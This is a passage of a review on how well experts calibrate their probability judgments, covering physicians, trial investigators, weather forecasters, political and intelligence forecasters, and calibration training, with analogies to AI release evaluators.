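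Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most diagnoses are right but physicians in general underestimate how likely theirs are to be wrong. They put the error rate at up to 15% and wrote that many clinicians find it "inconceivable" that their own rate could be that high, according to *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality* (2008).

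Autopsies provide one of the few independent checks on diagnoses. ACEP Now's *Why Physicians Are Overconfident and How We Can Overcome It* describes a study in an intensive care unit, where autopsies contradicted 40% of the causes of death about which clinicians had been "completely certain". This shows that clinicians can often be wrong even when they feel certain, but the 40% figure can't be generalized to all such diagnoses. The patients had all been gravely ill and had died, and a wrong diagnosis may have contributed to some of the deaths.

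*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025), the most recent broad review, reports more mixed results. It found 77 studies that measured clinicians' confidence. Of these, 33 analysed calibration, 24 recorded confidence and accuracy but did not analyse calibration, and 20 did not measure accuracy. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence, particularly among trainees. Experience did not reliably improve calibration, though experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence. More than half of the studies used written cases, and in one comparison nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

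Clinicians were more confident but no more accurate when they received extra information about a patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. The same was true when they got the whole file at once instead of having to gather the facts themselves. Outside reviewers of AI systems often work from a long document that the company put together, and its length could reassure them in the same way.

The review has little on how clinicians judge the output of medical AI. It describes four studies, published between 1995 and 2020, of computer systems that suggest diagnoses. Accepting the computer's suggestion did not raise clinicians' confidence in one study, was associated with higher confidence and accuracy in another, and was associated with lower confidence in the other two. None of the studies shows whether clinicians were more confident in the computer's advice when it was right than when it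 was wrong. The systems were also much weaker than current ones.

Confidence can also refer to different things. Sloane and her colleagues found that physicians could be highly confident in their approach to a case while quite unsure of the final diagnosis. That is reasonable, but a patient who hears only that the doctor is confident may think the doctor means the diagnosis. Likewise, an AI company that says it is confident in its safety assessment might mean that it ran good tests, or that the system is safe.

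### Why experience teaches so little

Doctors who have seen thousands of coughing patients may still not know how many had pneumonia, because they don't test every patient. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that physicians relied on X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. The physicians learned what pneumonia looked like from the patients they chose to X-ray, so they came to prefer signs that predicted it less well than the signs found across all the cases.

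Suppose 200 patients have a cough and 40 of them also have crackling sounds in their lungs. A doctor who relies on crackles to detect pneumonia X-rays only those 40 and finds ten cases. Another ten patients have pneumonia without crackles and go home undiagnosed. Every case the doctor confirms has crackles, so the sign seems perfectly reliable, though it misses half the cases. The doctor could keep making this mistake for an entire career. An AI company that investigates only the models that look suspicious in its standard tests would likewise come to believe that those tests catch everything.

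Treatment also hides errors. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for what looks like pneumonia and the patient gets better, the diagnosis seems right, but a patient with a simple cold would have got better too. Patients a doctor wrongly sends home may recover on their own or see someone else. Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing tend to carry on as if they had heard good news. Doctors could find these errors by testing everyone, but Dawson notes that cost, ethics and practicality often rule out the definitive test.

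Doctors often do better when outcomes are harder to miss. Dawson compares how well they separate patients with and without a condition, using the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition received a higher estimate than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figure was 0.67 for sore throats, 0.73 for pneumonia in outpatients and 0.87 for heart attacks among emergency patients with chest pain. The heart attack estimates were also generally well calibrated, though those between 30% and 70% were too high. For deaths in intensive care, where doctors almost always learn the outcome, the figure was 0.83 to 0.90, but calibration varied.

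In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists did well at an even harder task, predicting the survival of 102 patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, they estimated the median survival time among similar patients, a low estimate that 10% would not reach, and a high estimate that 10% would outlive. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the median estimate. Ten percent died sooner than the low estimate and 17% outlived the high one, so the oncologists' ranges, in effect 80% ranges, contained 73% of the outcomes. The software developers' ranges for their own projects were meant to be almost certain to contain the outcome, but contained it only 21% to 44% of the time.

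The wording of the question may have helped, because an oncologist who thinks about a group of similar patients has to consider how much they differ. Accurate ranges for survival are very wide. The patients' survival times closely followed an exponential curve with a median of 12 months, and the middle 80% of such a curve runs from under two months to more than three years. The oncologists were calibrated because they gave similarly wide ranges, but they could still tell a particular patient little about how long he or she would live.

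Feedback can't fully explain these differences. Throat culture results are available within days, yet the sore throat estimates were among the worst. Doctors may not order cultures for every patient, or they may care more about not missing an infection than about getting the probability right.

### Predicting whether a treatment will work

A committee that approves a clinical trial, like one that releases an AI system, has to predict from limited tests what will happen with many more people. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman and his colleagues have asked several groups of experts to express such judgments as numbers. In their first study of oncologists, 137 specialists in three areas of cancer medicine estimated the chance that each of five trials in their own area would meet its main goal. The average forecast was 34%, close to the 40% that succeeded, but individual forecasts had a Brier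 score of 0.29. Kimmelman pointed out in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial* that the experts would have scored better by saying 50% every time. An algorithm trained on past success rates scored 0.19.

Forecasts can be nearly right on average and still score this poorly if they vary without tracking the outcomes. If half of all trials succeed, someone who says 20% or 80% at random is right on average but scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The oncologists' forecasts varied a good deal and barely distinguished the trials that succeeded from those that failed. The sample of trials was small, though, so a few surprising results could have hurt many specialists' scores at once.

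Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed lead investigators in many fields of medicine about their own trials. Of the 4,443 invited, 740 responded. The investigators estimated the probabilities that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, that the trial would recruit all the patients it planned to, and that it would finish on time. The usual success rates were about 48% for the treatment, 54% for recruitment and 27% for timing. The last column of the table shows the scores someone would have got by predicting these rates for every trial.

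| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment shows a benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trial recruits all its patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Trial finishes on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did worst on recruitment and timing, over which they had some control. A third were at least 90% sure of finishing on time. The scoring was strict, since a trial that recruited 99 of 100 patients or closed a day late counted as a failure. The base rates for recruitment and timing also came from trials of the same years, so nobody could have looked them up in advance. Even so, the investigators would have scored better on both by always answering 50%, which requires no data.

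Investigators had some knowledge of whether the treatment would work, even though their predictions scored no better than a coin toss. When an investigator whose trial succeeded was compared with one whose trial failed, the first had given the higher probability about three times in four. Calibration error added 0.064 to the investigators' score, which roughly cancelled what they gained from this knowledge. Without that error they would have scored about 0.19, though this figure is probably too favourable because it comes from only 104 trials. A funder who corrected for the investigators' optimism could therefore learn more from their predictions than from the base rate.

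About one in five investigators was at least 90% sure that the treatment would show a benefit. Researchers commonly design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, if that effect is real. An investigator who accepts that design should rarely give a probability above 80%, however promising the drug is. Some investigators may have been projecting confidence in their own work, and they were not paid for accurate predictions.

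Experts did better in a larger study that was not limited to their own trials. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers. The specialists scored 0.21 to 0.22, with or without a short training, and their calibration error was only 0.01. This study covered more trials than the first, so it is somewhat better evidence about cancer experts, and it suggests they can predict results to a modest degree.

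These specialists had a calibration error of 0.01, against 0.064 for the lead investigators. People may judge other people's projects more soberly than their own, which would explain the difference, but the two studies also covered different diseases and kinds of trial. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues also cite a study of neurologists in which researchers working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were.

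## Forecasters and intelligence analysts: what long records of scored judgments show

Few clinicians learn how often their "90% likely" diagnoses are right. For decades, American weather forecasters have been able to check how often it rains when they give a 90% chance, because they publish a chance of rain every day and rain gauges record the result. Researchers have also scored tens of thousands of forecasts by political experts and a few thousand by intelligence analysts. Their questions are more like those of AI evaluators than rain forecasts are, because each question is different and the outcome is sometimes open to argument.

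### Chances of rain

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. A forecast of 30% means a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a given point, in practice the official rain gauge, within a stated period. By the 1970s the forecasters had years of practice, and *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that they could state such probabilities reliably.

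*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports an experiment in St. Louis in which fourteen forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts over one winter for an area with 20 rain gauges. Their average forecast probability of rain at a point was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequency, 22.7%. The individual probabilities were also close to the actual frequencies, so the average was not accurate merely because errors cancelled. Low probabilities were slightly too high and high ones slightly too low.

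The forecasters also estimated the chance of rain at one or more of the 20 gauges, which was not part of their usual work. They put it at 24% on average, and it happened 33% of the time. Rain somewhere in an area is at least as likely as rain at any one point in it, yet in 59 of the 771 sets the forecasters gave it a lower probability than rain at the most likely point, and in 689 they gave the two the same probability.

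The forecasters knew as much about the weather when they answered the second question as when they answered the first, but they lacked practice. Winkler and Murphy thought feedback might teach them to correct the error. AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. Someone who judges well whether one tester will get past a safeguard may barely raise the estimate when asked whether any of a million users will.

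Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, also tested ranges that two experienced forecasters in Denver gave for the day's high or low temperature. Their 50% ranges contained the true figure 45.5% of the time, and their 75% ranges contained it 73.5% of the time. The ranges were less than half as wide as ranges calculated from past temperatures for the same month, so the forecasters did not achieve this by making them very wide.

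Two other Denver forecasters had to use ranges of a fixed width and say how likely each was to contain the true temperature. They gave average probabilities of 60% for the narrower ranges and 80% for the wider ones, but were right only 46% and 66% of the time. In Jørgensen and Teigen's experiment, by contrast, judging a given range had eliminated software estimators' overconfidence. Only two forecasters used each method in Denver, so the difference between the two pairs' results may come from the people rather than the method.

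### Where weather forecasts go wrong

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of the commercial broadcaster's forecasts for 42 American locations. Its same-day forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a 40% to 90% chance of rain, but when they gave a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

Bickel and Kim point to the company's software as the explanation, rather than to deliberate exaggeration for viewers who mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day. The company's forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", instead of setting the probability directly. A program then adjusted the numbers to fit, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same. Evaluators who choose a risk category from a menu could have the same problem if someone later converts the category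 into a number.

The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, were worse than stating the usual frequency of rain. Nearly a quarter of the eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance. Although the weather is hard to predict eight days ahead, the company could have been well calibrated by giving the usual frequency, about 21%, every time. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar AI system can use this method only if someone has recorded what happened to similar systems.

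Rare events are harder to learn from, even for someone who makes a forecast every day. A forecaster who gives a destructive tornado a 1 in 1,000 chance each day should expect three or four in ten years. If the true chance were twice as high, there would still be about a 15% chance of four or fewer, so even a decade of daily forecasts might not reveal the error. The catastrophes that AI companies worry about should be much rarer than that.

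### Why weather forecasters are calibrated

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock attribute weather forecasters' calibration to making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear and timely feedback. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated groups. Both groups also find out quickly whether they were right.

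It also helps that everyone agrees on how to decide whether it rained. When Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain anywhere in the area. But the official observation came from a single gauge, so forecasters who used their own definition could still discover that it didn't fit the results.

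Feedback may not fully explain why weather forecasters are well calibrated, because they also have computer predictions to start from. Feedback on calibration does not give forecasters the knowledge they need for resolution, which is the ability to distinguish cases where an event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* reports that National Weather Service rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but lacked some resolution.

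### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years, starting in the mid-1980s. They were anonymous volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions. The larger figure is about three times 28,000, so it probably counts each of the three outcomes separately.

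When the political experts Philip Tetlock studied were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened only about 70% of the time, he said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat every group of experts.

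Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts Tetlock studied forecast badly, but other people did worse. Some knowledge improved forecasts, but further knowledge added almost nothing. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think that distinguished specialists read emerging situations better than attentive newspaper readers do.

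The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials or politics. Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and often qualified their conclusions "foxes". Hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rules, though not by much.

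Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that better-known experts were slightly less accurate. Tetlock's explanation is that television producers prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who thinks that probably nothing will happen. If so, the media may simply pick overconfident experts, and fame need not make experts less accurate. The software professionals who preferred the developer with narrow ranges also favored confidence, and an AI company that chooses outside reviewers for their prominence or firm conclusions may be selecting for overconfidence too.

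### Replies to Tetlock

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but argued on the blog Econlib (2007) that its questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock had left out questions he considered dumb, which experts would have got right. Random guessers also benefited from choosing among three sensible outcomes that someone else had written.

Caplan's objection explains the experts' low accuracy better than it explains their overconfidence. An expert who can't tell which of three outcomes is coming can avoid overconfidence by giving each a probability of about a third. But leaving out the easy questions probably did make the experts look more overconfident than they are about their subject as a whole, because of the hard-easy effect.

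In a reply in Cato Unbound, the finance professor John Cochrane argued that economists mostly study conditional questions, such as how much a stimulus would add to output if passed. He thought hedgehogs were better at these, citing Milton Friedman, who warned in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. A few successes don't show that hedgehogs are generally better, since others have been just as sure and wrong. But Gardner and Tetlock conceded in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that Tetlock's study had failed to capture conditional forecasting. Readiness judgments are conditional, because they are about what will happen if a company releases a system with particular safeguards, so Tetlock's results apply to them only indirectly.

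The economist Robin Hanson asked why so few organisations check their forecasts. He had tried to sell companies internal betting markets on sales and completion dates. They usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. He suggested that managers need to keep up support for their projects and don't want a record showing that respected colleagues had serious doubts. If he is right, a company with a product to launch will rarely choose to set up the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get.

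### The Canadian intelligence forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found a very different record in a Canadian government unit that writes intelligence assessments for senior officials. They scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened.

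The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. In Murphy's split, this is the calibration term (0.016) minus the resolution term (0.182) plus the base-rate term (0.240). Resolution was 76% of the maximum possible, against about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. When one event happened and another didn't, the analysts had given the first a higher probability about 94% of the time. The comparable figures for physicians ranged from 67% for sore throats to at most 90% for deaths in intensive care.

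The analysts and Tetlock's experts answered different questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't mean that the analysts were several times better. Compared with always stating the base rate, the analysts reduced the Brier score by 69%, while The Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts reduced it by 36%. That difference isn't evidence that intelligence analysts understand the Middle East better than meteorologists understand the day's weather. The analysts chose which forecasts to make, and some may have been easy. However, Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy forecasts explained the analysts' performance, using 2,013 forecasts that used verbal probabilities, and found no support for this. The analysts did just as well on the judgments that their reports highlighted as most important.

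Vague wording also kept some forecasts out of the main score. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with a number, about a fifth had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly right or wrong would raise the Brier score only to 0.090, and treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% would raise it to 0.097, so the result is still good when these forecasts are included.

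### Too little confidence, and a simple correction

Unlike Tetlock's experts, the analysts were underconfident, by 7.6 percentage points on average. They could separate what would happen from what wouldn't better than their probabilities implied. Mandel and Barnes tried to correct this with a formula that pushes each probability f away from 50%:

new probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

When a is 1, the forecasts stay the same, and larger values change them more. A value of 2.2 worked best. Because the analysts' scale had only nine points, Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each result to the nearest one.

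| Analyst's probability | After the formula | Nearest point on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

Probabilities below 50% move down similarly. The typical gap between stated probability and frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2 with the formula and 4.6 with the rounded version. That is a large improvement for very little work, but Mandel and Barnes chose the value of 2.2 to fit the forecasts they tested it on, so the formula would probably help less with new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it. It would make Tetlock's experts more overconfident, raising their 90% forecasts, which came true about 70% of the time, to 99%.

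The rounded version has another drawback for safety judgments, because it turns 90% into certainty. This did little harm to the average score in the Canadian data. But a company that read "90% likely to be safe" as "safe" would stop preparing for the failures the evaluator had warned about.

### Accountability and the direction of error

The analysts were more underconfident when forecasts were harder or more important to policymakers. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. It was 7.1 points for more important forecasts and 4.4 for less important ones. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this, because analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. This is plausible, but they did not measure accountability, and difficulty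 and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

A later test gives the idea mixed support. Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about city populations and expected them to be overconfident, because nobody would hold them to account on that subject. Before any training, the analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident on true-or-false questions. Some of their caution at work may therefore be habit or depend on the form of the question.

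The Canadian analysts were fairly well calibrated, even though intelligence analysts rarely get timely or thorough feedback on their accuracy. This also complicates the view that calibration comes from feedback. Managers reviewed every forecast, and colleagues and other officials often commented, which may have caught some errors before the outcome was known. But even with this review, the analysts were underconfident. Events they called 75% likely happened roughly 90% of the time, which a regular scorecard would have shown them.

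A pundit gets more airtime by sounding certain, while the Canadian analysts had reason to fear overstating their case. In release decisions, making evaluators more accountable could therefore worsen their calibration if the people they answer to punish only one kind of mistake, such as delaying a safe system or missing a dangerous one.

Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in intelligence work, but it can do harm when the risk is very small. The Canadian analysts tended to choose probabilities too close to 50%. If an evaluator did the same and rated a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as 1 in 20, the company might withhold a system that it should release. The Canadian scale had no point between zero and 1 in 10, so we can't tell even from this excellent record whether the analysts could distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 one.

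## Experiments on calibration training and its transfer

Someone who judges two to four AI releases a year can't learn calibration from daily practice and feedback, as weather forecasters do. Calibration courses try to fit the practice into a few hours by using questions with known answers, usually trivia. A course helps AI evaluators only if the improvement in calibration carries over to their own work. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean improvement on a kind of question that wasn't in the training. Transfer is near if the new questions resemble the practice questions, and far if they don't.

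### What a course consists of

Kelly and Mandel gave their 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours online and includes six tests, with 200 questions in all. Half are true-or-false questions, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, and participants say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% to 100%. For the other half, participants estimate a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains it.

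After the tests, participants get outcome feedback, which gives the right answers, and performance feedback, which compares their confidence with their accuracy. A participant who learns that only four of their ten 90% ranges contained the answer can use that in setting every later range, whereas learning that Shakespeare was born in 1564 helps with one question.

The course also teaches ways to check a probability before settling on it. One is the equivalent-bet test, in which participants choose between two imaginary games. Suppose someone says they are 90% sure of an answer. In the first game, they win $1,000 if the answer is right. In the second, they spin a wheel that gives them a 90% chance of winning $1,000. If they would rather spin the wheel, they are less than 90% sure and should lower their probability. If they would rather bet on their answer, they should raise it. They repeat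 the comparison with each new probability until they have no preference.

For a 90% range, participants test each end separately. If the question is when Shakespeare was born, they should be 95% sure that he was born after the lower limit and 95% sure that he was born before the upper one. At first, most people would rather bet on a wheel with a 90% chance of winning than on their own range. They then widen the range, but not enough, so the course advises them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it.

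Another technique is the premortem, in which participants assume their answer is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and then adjust the answer. An AI evaluator who is 95% sure a system is safe could assume it caused a serious incident in its first month and try to explain how. The evidence for such exercises is mixed. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which people judged better after looking for reasons they might be wrong, but report little support for methods that ask people to consider alternatives to their best guess.

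Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells the course, says 80% of participants become perfectly calibrated on trivia within a few hours. He also says the training predicts later success in real forecasting, citing his own data and a controlled, non-randomized trial. The first claim is hard to establish with short tests. Participants give 20 ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, and learn that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 do. But someone whose ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time would still reach 14 on about 60% of such tests.

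### Early experiments

According to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks in 1961 and found that their calibration improved on those tasks and, to a lesser extent, on a separate task.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants learned a great deal, but almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. Evaluators could therefore get most of the benefit of a long course in an afternoon.

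The training transferred only partly, as participants improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of them had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so a company might want to test its evaluators before paying to train them.

Babadimas and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose, who trained people on general knowledge and then tested their memory as eyewitnesses. The training made people less overconfident about what they remembered, but did not improve their calibration or resolution. This can happen if people become less sure of everything, including what they remembered correctly.

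### Petroleum students

Babadimas and colleagues tested whether calibration training on general-knowledge questions helps people with questions in their own field, which is the kind of transfer AI evaluators would need. The participants were 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school in Adelaide, Australia. For each question, they gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer.

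Everyone first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then emailed 25 participants a document that explained overconfidence, plotted each person's ranges against the true answers, compared their results with the others', and advised them how to improve. The other 29, the control group, got no feedback. Finally, everyone answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

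Before training, the trained group's ranges contained the truth 42% of the time. After training, this hit rate was 59% on general knowledge questions, still 21 points short of the 80% they claimed, and about 50% on the petroleum questions. The control group's hit rate was around 50% on all three tests.

Whether the training appears to have transferred depends on what the trained group's petroleum score is compared with. The group did 8 points better on petroleum than on its first test, about half of its 17-point gain on general knowledge. But it did no better on petroleum than the untrained control group. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the trained group's slightly lower starting score may have hidden some transfer, and conclude only that any transfer was incomplete. The comparison with the control group is probably more reliable, because both groups answered the same petroleum questions.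 The comparison with the first test is valid only if the general-knowledge and petroleum questions were equally hard.

The way the researchers formed the groups makes both comparisons less reliable. They divided people so that both groups had similar scores on the first test, rather than assigning them at random. They then gave the trained group a four-question quiz on the document and moved two people who did badly to the control group, which left the trained group with the people who had read the material. Also, 72% of the control group had previously learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group.

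That difference may not have affected the result, because participants who had already learned about calibration were no better calibrated than the others. This is itself discouraging, since many of them had taken a university course that covered the subject.

Babadimas and colleagues think that the students may not have recognized that a lesson about the Nile also applied to sandstone. Research on problem-solving has found that people often fail to apply a known solution to a new problem that looks different, and that a hint helps. If so, an easy remedy is to remind people to use their training just before they answer questions in their own field. The experiment did not include such a reminder. It was also an undergraduate project with little time and few participants, so it could easily have missed a small transfer effect.

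### Better judgment or just less confidence?

Kelly and Mandel tested their analysts about a week before the course and usually a day or two after it. Each time, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave twenty 90% confidence ranges, all about city populations.

The participants' ranges, which had been too narrow, became much better calibrated after the course. But on the true-or-false questions, where they were already underconfident, they became more so. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only one type of question, the course would have looked either very effective or harmful, depending on which type they chose.

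The analysts were still overconfident by more than 10 percentage points on ranges and underconfident by more than 10 on true-or-false questions. These errors cancelled out when the two kinds of question were averaged, so the analysts' average overconfidence was only 1 point, down from 21. A company that measured only its evaluators' average bias could miss errors in the same way.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence instead of improving their ability to tell when they were likely to be right. The analysts became less confident both where they had been too confident and where they had been too cautious, whereas an improvement in this ability would have made them more confident where they had been too cautious. Those who improved most on one kind of question also did not tend to improve more on the other, though one might expect them to if both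 improvements came from the same skill.

The lack of a correlation is weak evidence because each test had only 20 questions. On a test that short, luck alone typically moves an analyst's share of right answers by about 9 percentage points, which could hide a real link between the two improvements. The rise in underconfidence is more convincing. The analysts' accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 80% before the course to 76% after it, so their confidence must have fallen by more than that.

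There was no control group, so something other than the course could have changed the analysts' answers, such as having taken a similar test the week before. But there are good reasons to expect the course to lower confidence. It covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and includes repeated warnings that participants are probably overconfident. A premortem can also give people reasons to doubt an answer they already doubted too much. A course that warned equally against both errors might work better.

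An older experiment supports this explanation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 12 untrained people with 15 whom they had trained three months to a year earlier. All of them answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. The trained group was significantly better calibrated. It was also much more careful about claiming certainty:

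| Group | Share of answers given with 100% confidence | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 85% |
| Trained | 9.6% | 96% |

The training produced a useful and lasting improvement in calibration. When the untrained people said they were certain, they were wrong about one time in seven, compared with one in 25 for the trained people.

But the trained people were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Across all participants, accuracy fell from 81% on the easier half to 58% on the harder half. Ideally, confidence would have fallen as much as accuracy. On average, the trained people's confidence fell only 30% as much as their accuracy, and the untrained people's fell 37% as much, a difference that was not significant.

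Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspected that the trained group had done well only because the new test happened to be as hard as the training. People got two-thirds of the questions right in both, so the level of confidence they had learned in training was still about right. The same confidence would have been too low on much easier questions and too high on much harder ones. An evaluator who practises on routine updates could have this problem when judging a model with new abilities.

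The experiment also included eight people who had studied calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They were better than the other groups at noticing hard questions. When questions got harder, their confidence fell 60% as much as their accuracy. But all eight were underconfident, by about 7 percentage points on average. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the group had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that it overcorrected. Evaluators who read a lot about overconfident experts may also overcorrect.

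Lowering confidence still helps people who are overconfident, as the software developers and internists were. But a course that only lowers confidence could make an underconfident evaluator's calibration worse, so a company would have to know whether its evaluators are overconfident or underconfident before enrolling them. The same evaluator may also be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, as the analysts were.

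### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence for training comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training, and to working alone or in teams. In the second year, many returning forecasters stayed in their existing groups.

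The training took about 45 minutes. Forecasters learned to start with how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to avoid errors such as overconfidence. The training lowered their Brier scores in both years. In the first year, people working alone scored 0.40 without training and 0.36 with it on forecasts they made midway through the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% on every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

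The training improved resolution as well as calibration. Lower confidence alone can't explain the better resolution, because if a forecaster changed every 90% to 80% and every 70% to 65%, the same events would still be grouped together and the resolution term would stay the same. The trained forecasters must have become better at telling which events would happen. They had learned how to make a forecast as well as how confident to be in it, which may be why they improved in a way that the trivia-trained groups did not. Similar training for AI evaluators would need records of how often earlier systems had failed.

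Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied three years of the same tournament, with 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people. They compared the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened:

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
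|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. About two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. Kelly and Mandel's explanation therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the effect on overconfidence.

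Even the untrained forecasters were only about 4 points overconfident, so the training had little overconfidence to correct. Moore and colleagues could not determine why these volunteers were so well calibrated. The volunteers were unusually educated and motivated, and a leaderboard showed them updated Brier scores whenever a question closed. This feedback may have kept the effect of the training from fading. Evaluators who rarely learn whether their verdicts were right might lose the benefit sooner.

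IARPA also avoided questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered them too easy. The tournament's results are therefore little evidence about training people to judge small risks. A surprising event can give even trained forecasters a bad score. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One bad score doesn't mean that 20% was a poor estimate, but safety evaluators also judge events that usually don't happen, and their estimates could look just as bad when one does.

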